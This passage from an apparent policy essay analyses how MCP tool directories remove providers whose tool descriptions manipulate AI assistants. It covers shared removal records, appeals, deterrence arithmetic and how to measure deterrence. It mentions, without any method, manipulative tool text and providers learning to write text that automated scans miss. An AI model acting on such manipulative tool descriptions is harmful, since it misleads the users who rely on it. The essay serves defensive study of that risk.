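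When the MCP Registry removes a server, it marks it as "deleted" but normally keeps its description and other data available to the stores that copy from the registry. Those stores can then drop the server too. The registry expects them to collect new data about once an hour, so news of a removal could spread much faster than a court order against a counterfeit shop. The registry resembles the law merchant in keeping a record that others can check, but the other stores have no particular reason to consult it, and the mark does not carry over when a provider opens a new account.

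The large directories are not linked in this way. Anthropic's is independent of the MCP Registry, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules mention sharing removals with other stores. This matters because one server can supply the same tool descriptions to several assistants. Suppose a provider earns equal profit from three stores and manipulation raises its sales in all of them. If only one store catches and excludes it, it loses a third of its future profit, and the largest gain that exclusion can deter falls from 999 a day to 333. A shared record of removals would restore the full penalty, but it would also spread one store's mistakes to the others.

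Appeals reduce the harm from such mistakes. Developers can appeal to OpenAI over removals, rejected submissions and flagged tool changes, though automatic updates pause during an appeal about a tool. The MCP Registry takes appeals as public posts on GitHub. Anthropic's directory terms do not provide for an appeal, but developers can email its review team.

A good appeals process strengthens deterrence, because a provider that expects to stay on the platform after an honest mistake has more to lose by cheating. In the earlier example, a 0.1% daily chance of wrongful exclusion lowered the largest deterrable gain from 999 a day to about 450. If appeals immediately overturned half of those exclusions and never reinstated a guilty provider, the largest deterrable gain would rise to about 630.

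### What counts of removals leave out

Published rules cannot show whether any of this changes providers' behaviour. Records of removals would help, but they would leave out manipulation that the store missed. If a store with 10,000 listings removes 50 for manipulation in a year, it may have caught half of 100 manipulative listings or 1% of 5,000, so the count alone doesn't show how common manipulation is or how often it is punished.

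Incident reports have a similar bias because they cover only what somebody has discovered, and a tool that steals passwords is easier to recognise than a description that slightly exaggerates. An offender that returns under another name will also look new unless investigators connect the two names. A low rate of repeat offences could therefore mean either that exclusion works or that offenders return under new names without being recognised.

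Deterred providers are the hardest to count because when a threat works, there are no violations to record, as in the law merchant's honest equilibrium. A store that removed no plugins for a year might have deterred manipulation very well, or it might have had no way to detect it.

Researchers could adapt Mayzlin and colleagues' comparison of TripAdvisor and Expedia by looking at servers listed in both the lightly moderated MCP Registry and a directory that reviews its listings. If the same provider makes bolder claims in the registry, the directory's review probably makes a difference. Researchers could not tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from providers holding back and how much from reviewers rejecting bolder text.

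The stores could distinguish the two using data they already handle. OpenAI knows which tool changes its scans held back and which provider submitted them. If providers made fewer manipulative changes after a store announced a tougher penalty, while its checks stayed the same, that would be evidence of deterrence. The store would still need random audits, because a fall in flagged changes could also mean that providers had learned to write text the scan misses.
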